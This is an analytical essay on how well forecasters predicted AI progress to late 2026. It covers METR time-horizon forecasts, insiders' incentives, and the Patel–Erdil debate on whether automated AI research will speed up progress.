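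*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world affairs, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well.

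Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He says that this happened at Anthropic but accepts that it had not happened everywhere, and Mowshowitz considers the prediction clearly wrong. Todd, also judging his own forecasts, says he was right in a March 2025 article to expect pre-training, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better software around the model all to keep working, but that his figures for the end of 2026 were too low.

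Other evidence supports Todd's finding about experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier study in which experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on three standard benchmarks. In spring 2026, the institute asked about a stricter version of METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks a model completes 80% of the time. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours.

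| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for reaching eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| General public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The forecasts for eight hours also imply a sharp slowdown. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the 50% horizon doubled about every six months. At that pace, the figure would rise from 1.5 to eight hours in roughly 15 months, or by the summer of 2027.

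However, a forecaster's accuracy about the speed of progress is not evidence that they were right about its cause. Someone who expected larger pre-training runs to bring rapid progress would have predicted the speed well, even though much of the progress came from reasoning training. The AAAI respondents gave no date, so nothing that has happened so far can prove them wrong.

### What insiders know, and what they have at stake

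Company researchers see failed experiments, loss curves and unreleased models, so their judgement deserves weight on matters that outsiders cannot observe. According to the Orion reports, for example, employees had noticed the weak gains from pre-training months before the public could use the model. But O'Donovan and colleagues report that sociologists of technology have found that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed. An executive's confidence may therefore not reflect what the company's researchers think.

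Insiders also have money and reputations at stake. Anthropic benefits if investors believe more compute will keep producing better models, while Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, benefits if they believe new ideas matter more. The pseudonymous essay *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (2026) points out that Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, had an interest in showing that its research was accelerating.

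METR's assessment of that acceleration nevertheless led several forecasters to revise their forecasts. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development, moved his forecast for AI able to take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027, according to Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mowshowitz thinks the likelihood of that in 2027 is somewhat below 50%, and argues that forecasters should have responded months earlier to what the companies were already reporting. Anthropic's redactions limit outside checks, and groups such as METR also get access only at the companies' discretion, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

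### Patel and Erdil on the need for new ideas

Dwarkesh Patel, whose 2023 dialogue set out both sides of the scaling debate, is among those who have shortened their forecasts. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

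The main reason was mathematics. Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but by 2025 they had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In autumn 2026, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems chosen in 2000. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel answers that AI companies need this less than mathematicians do. A company wants training methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why, and Patel thinks deep learning has needed little new theory for 15 years.

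Patel remarks that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do a video editor's job. The forecast depends on AI finding the improvements that present methods still lack, by persistent trial and error and by combining known ideas. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that someone could have invented the Transformer two years earlier from ideas already in circulation. That is easier to see in hindsight, because researchers in 2015 also had many ideas that led nowhere, and choosing between them was part of the work.

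*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses a related objection from a reader named Cindy Wu: trial and error needs a score to optimize, and much of the difficulty is turning a vague goal into a score that a model cannot game. Patel replies that researchers already have good scores, such as loss on unseen text or how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. Important inventions also tend to help well beyond the task that produced them. Researchers designed the Transformer for translation and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming. This is a fair answer for ideas whose benefits appear in small, quick tests, but a weaker one for ideas that look unpromising until someone pays for a large run.

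Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 discussion hosted by Patel. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put it above 50%.

Erdil's doubts mainly concern resources. Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to keep finding large improvements with roughly fixed compute and data, and thinks that limitations such as models' slow learning from experience would soon disappear. Erdil considers the evidence for such a feedback loop insufficient. Someone could therefore forecast 2040 without expecting to wait for another breakthrough like the Transformer, because even a steady supply of good ideas could be slow to produce results if each one needs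 more compute to find and use. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas make a similar case, summarised in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. They find that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last, and conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find.

The clearest way to test Patel's view against Erdil's would be to see whether a company's models kept improving at the faster pace while its compute and data stayed fixed. Anthropic's recent acceleration is not such a test, because its compute was still growing.
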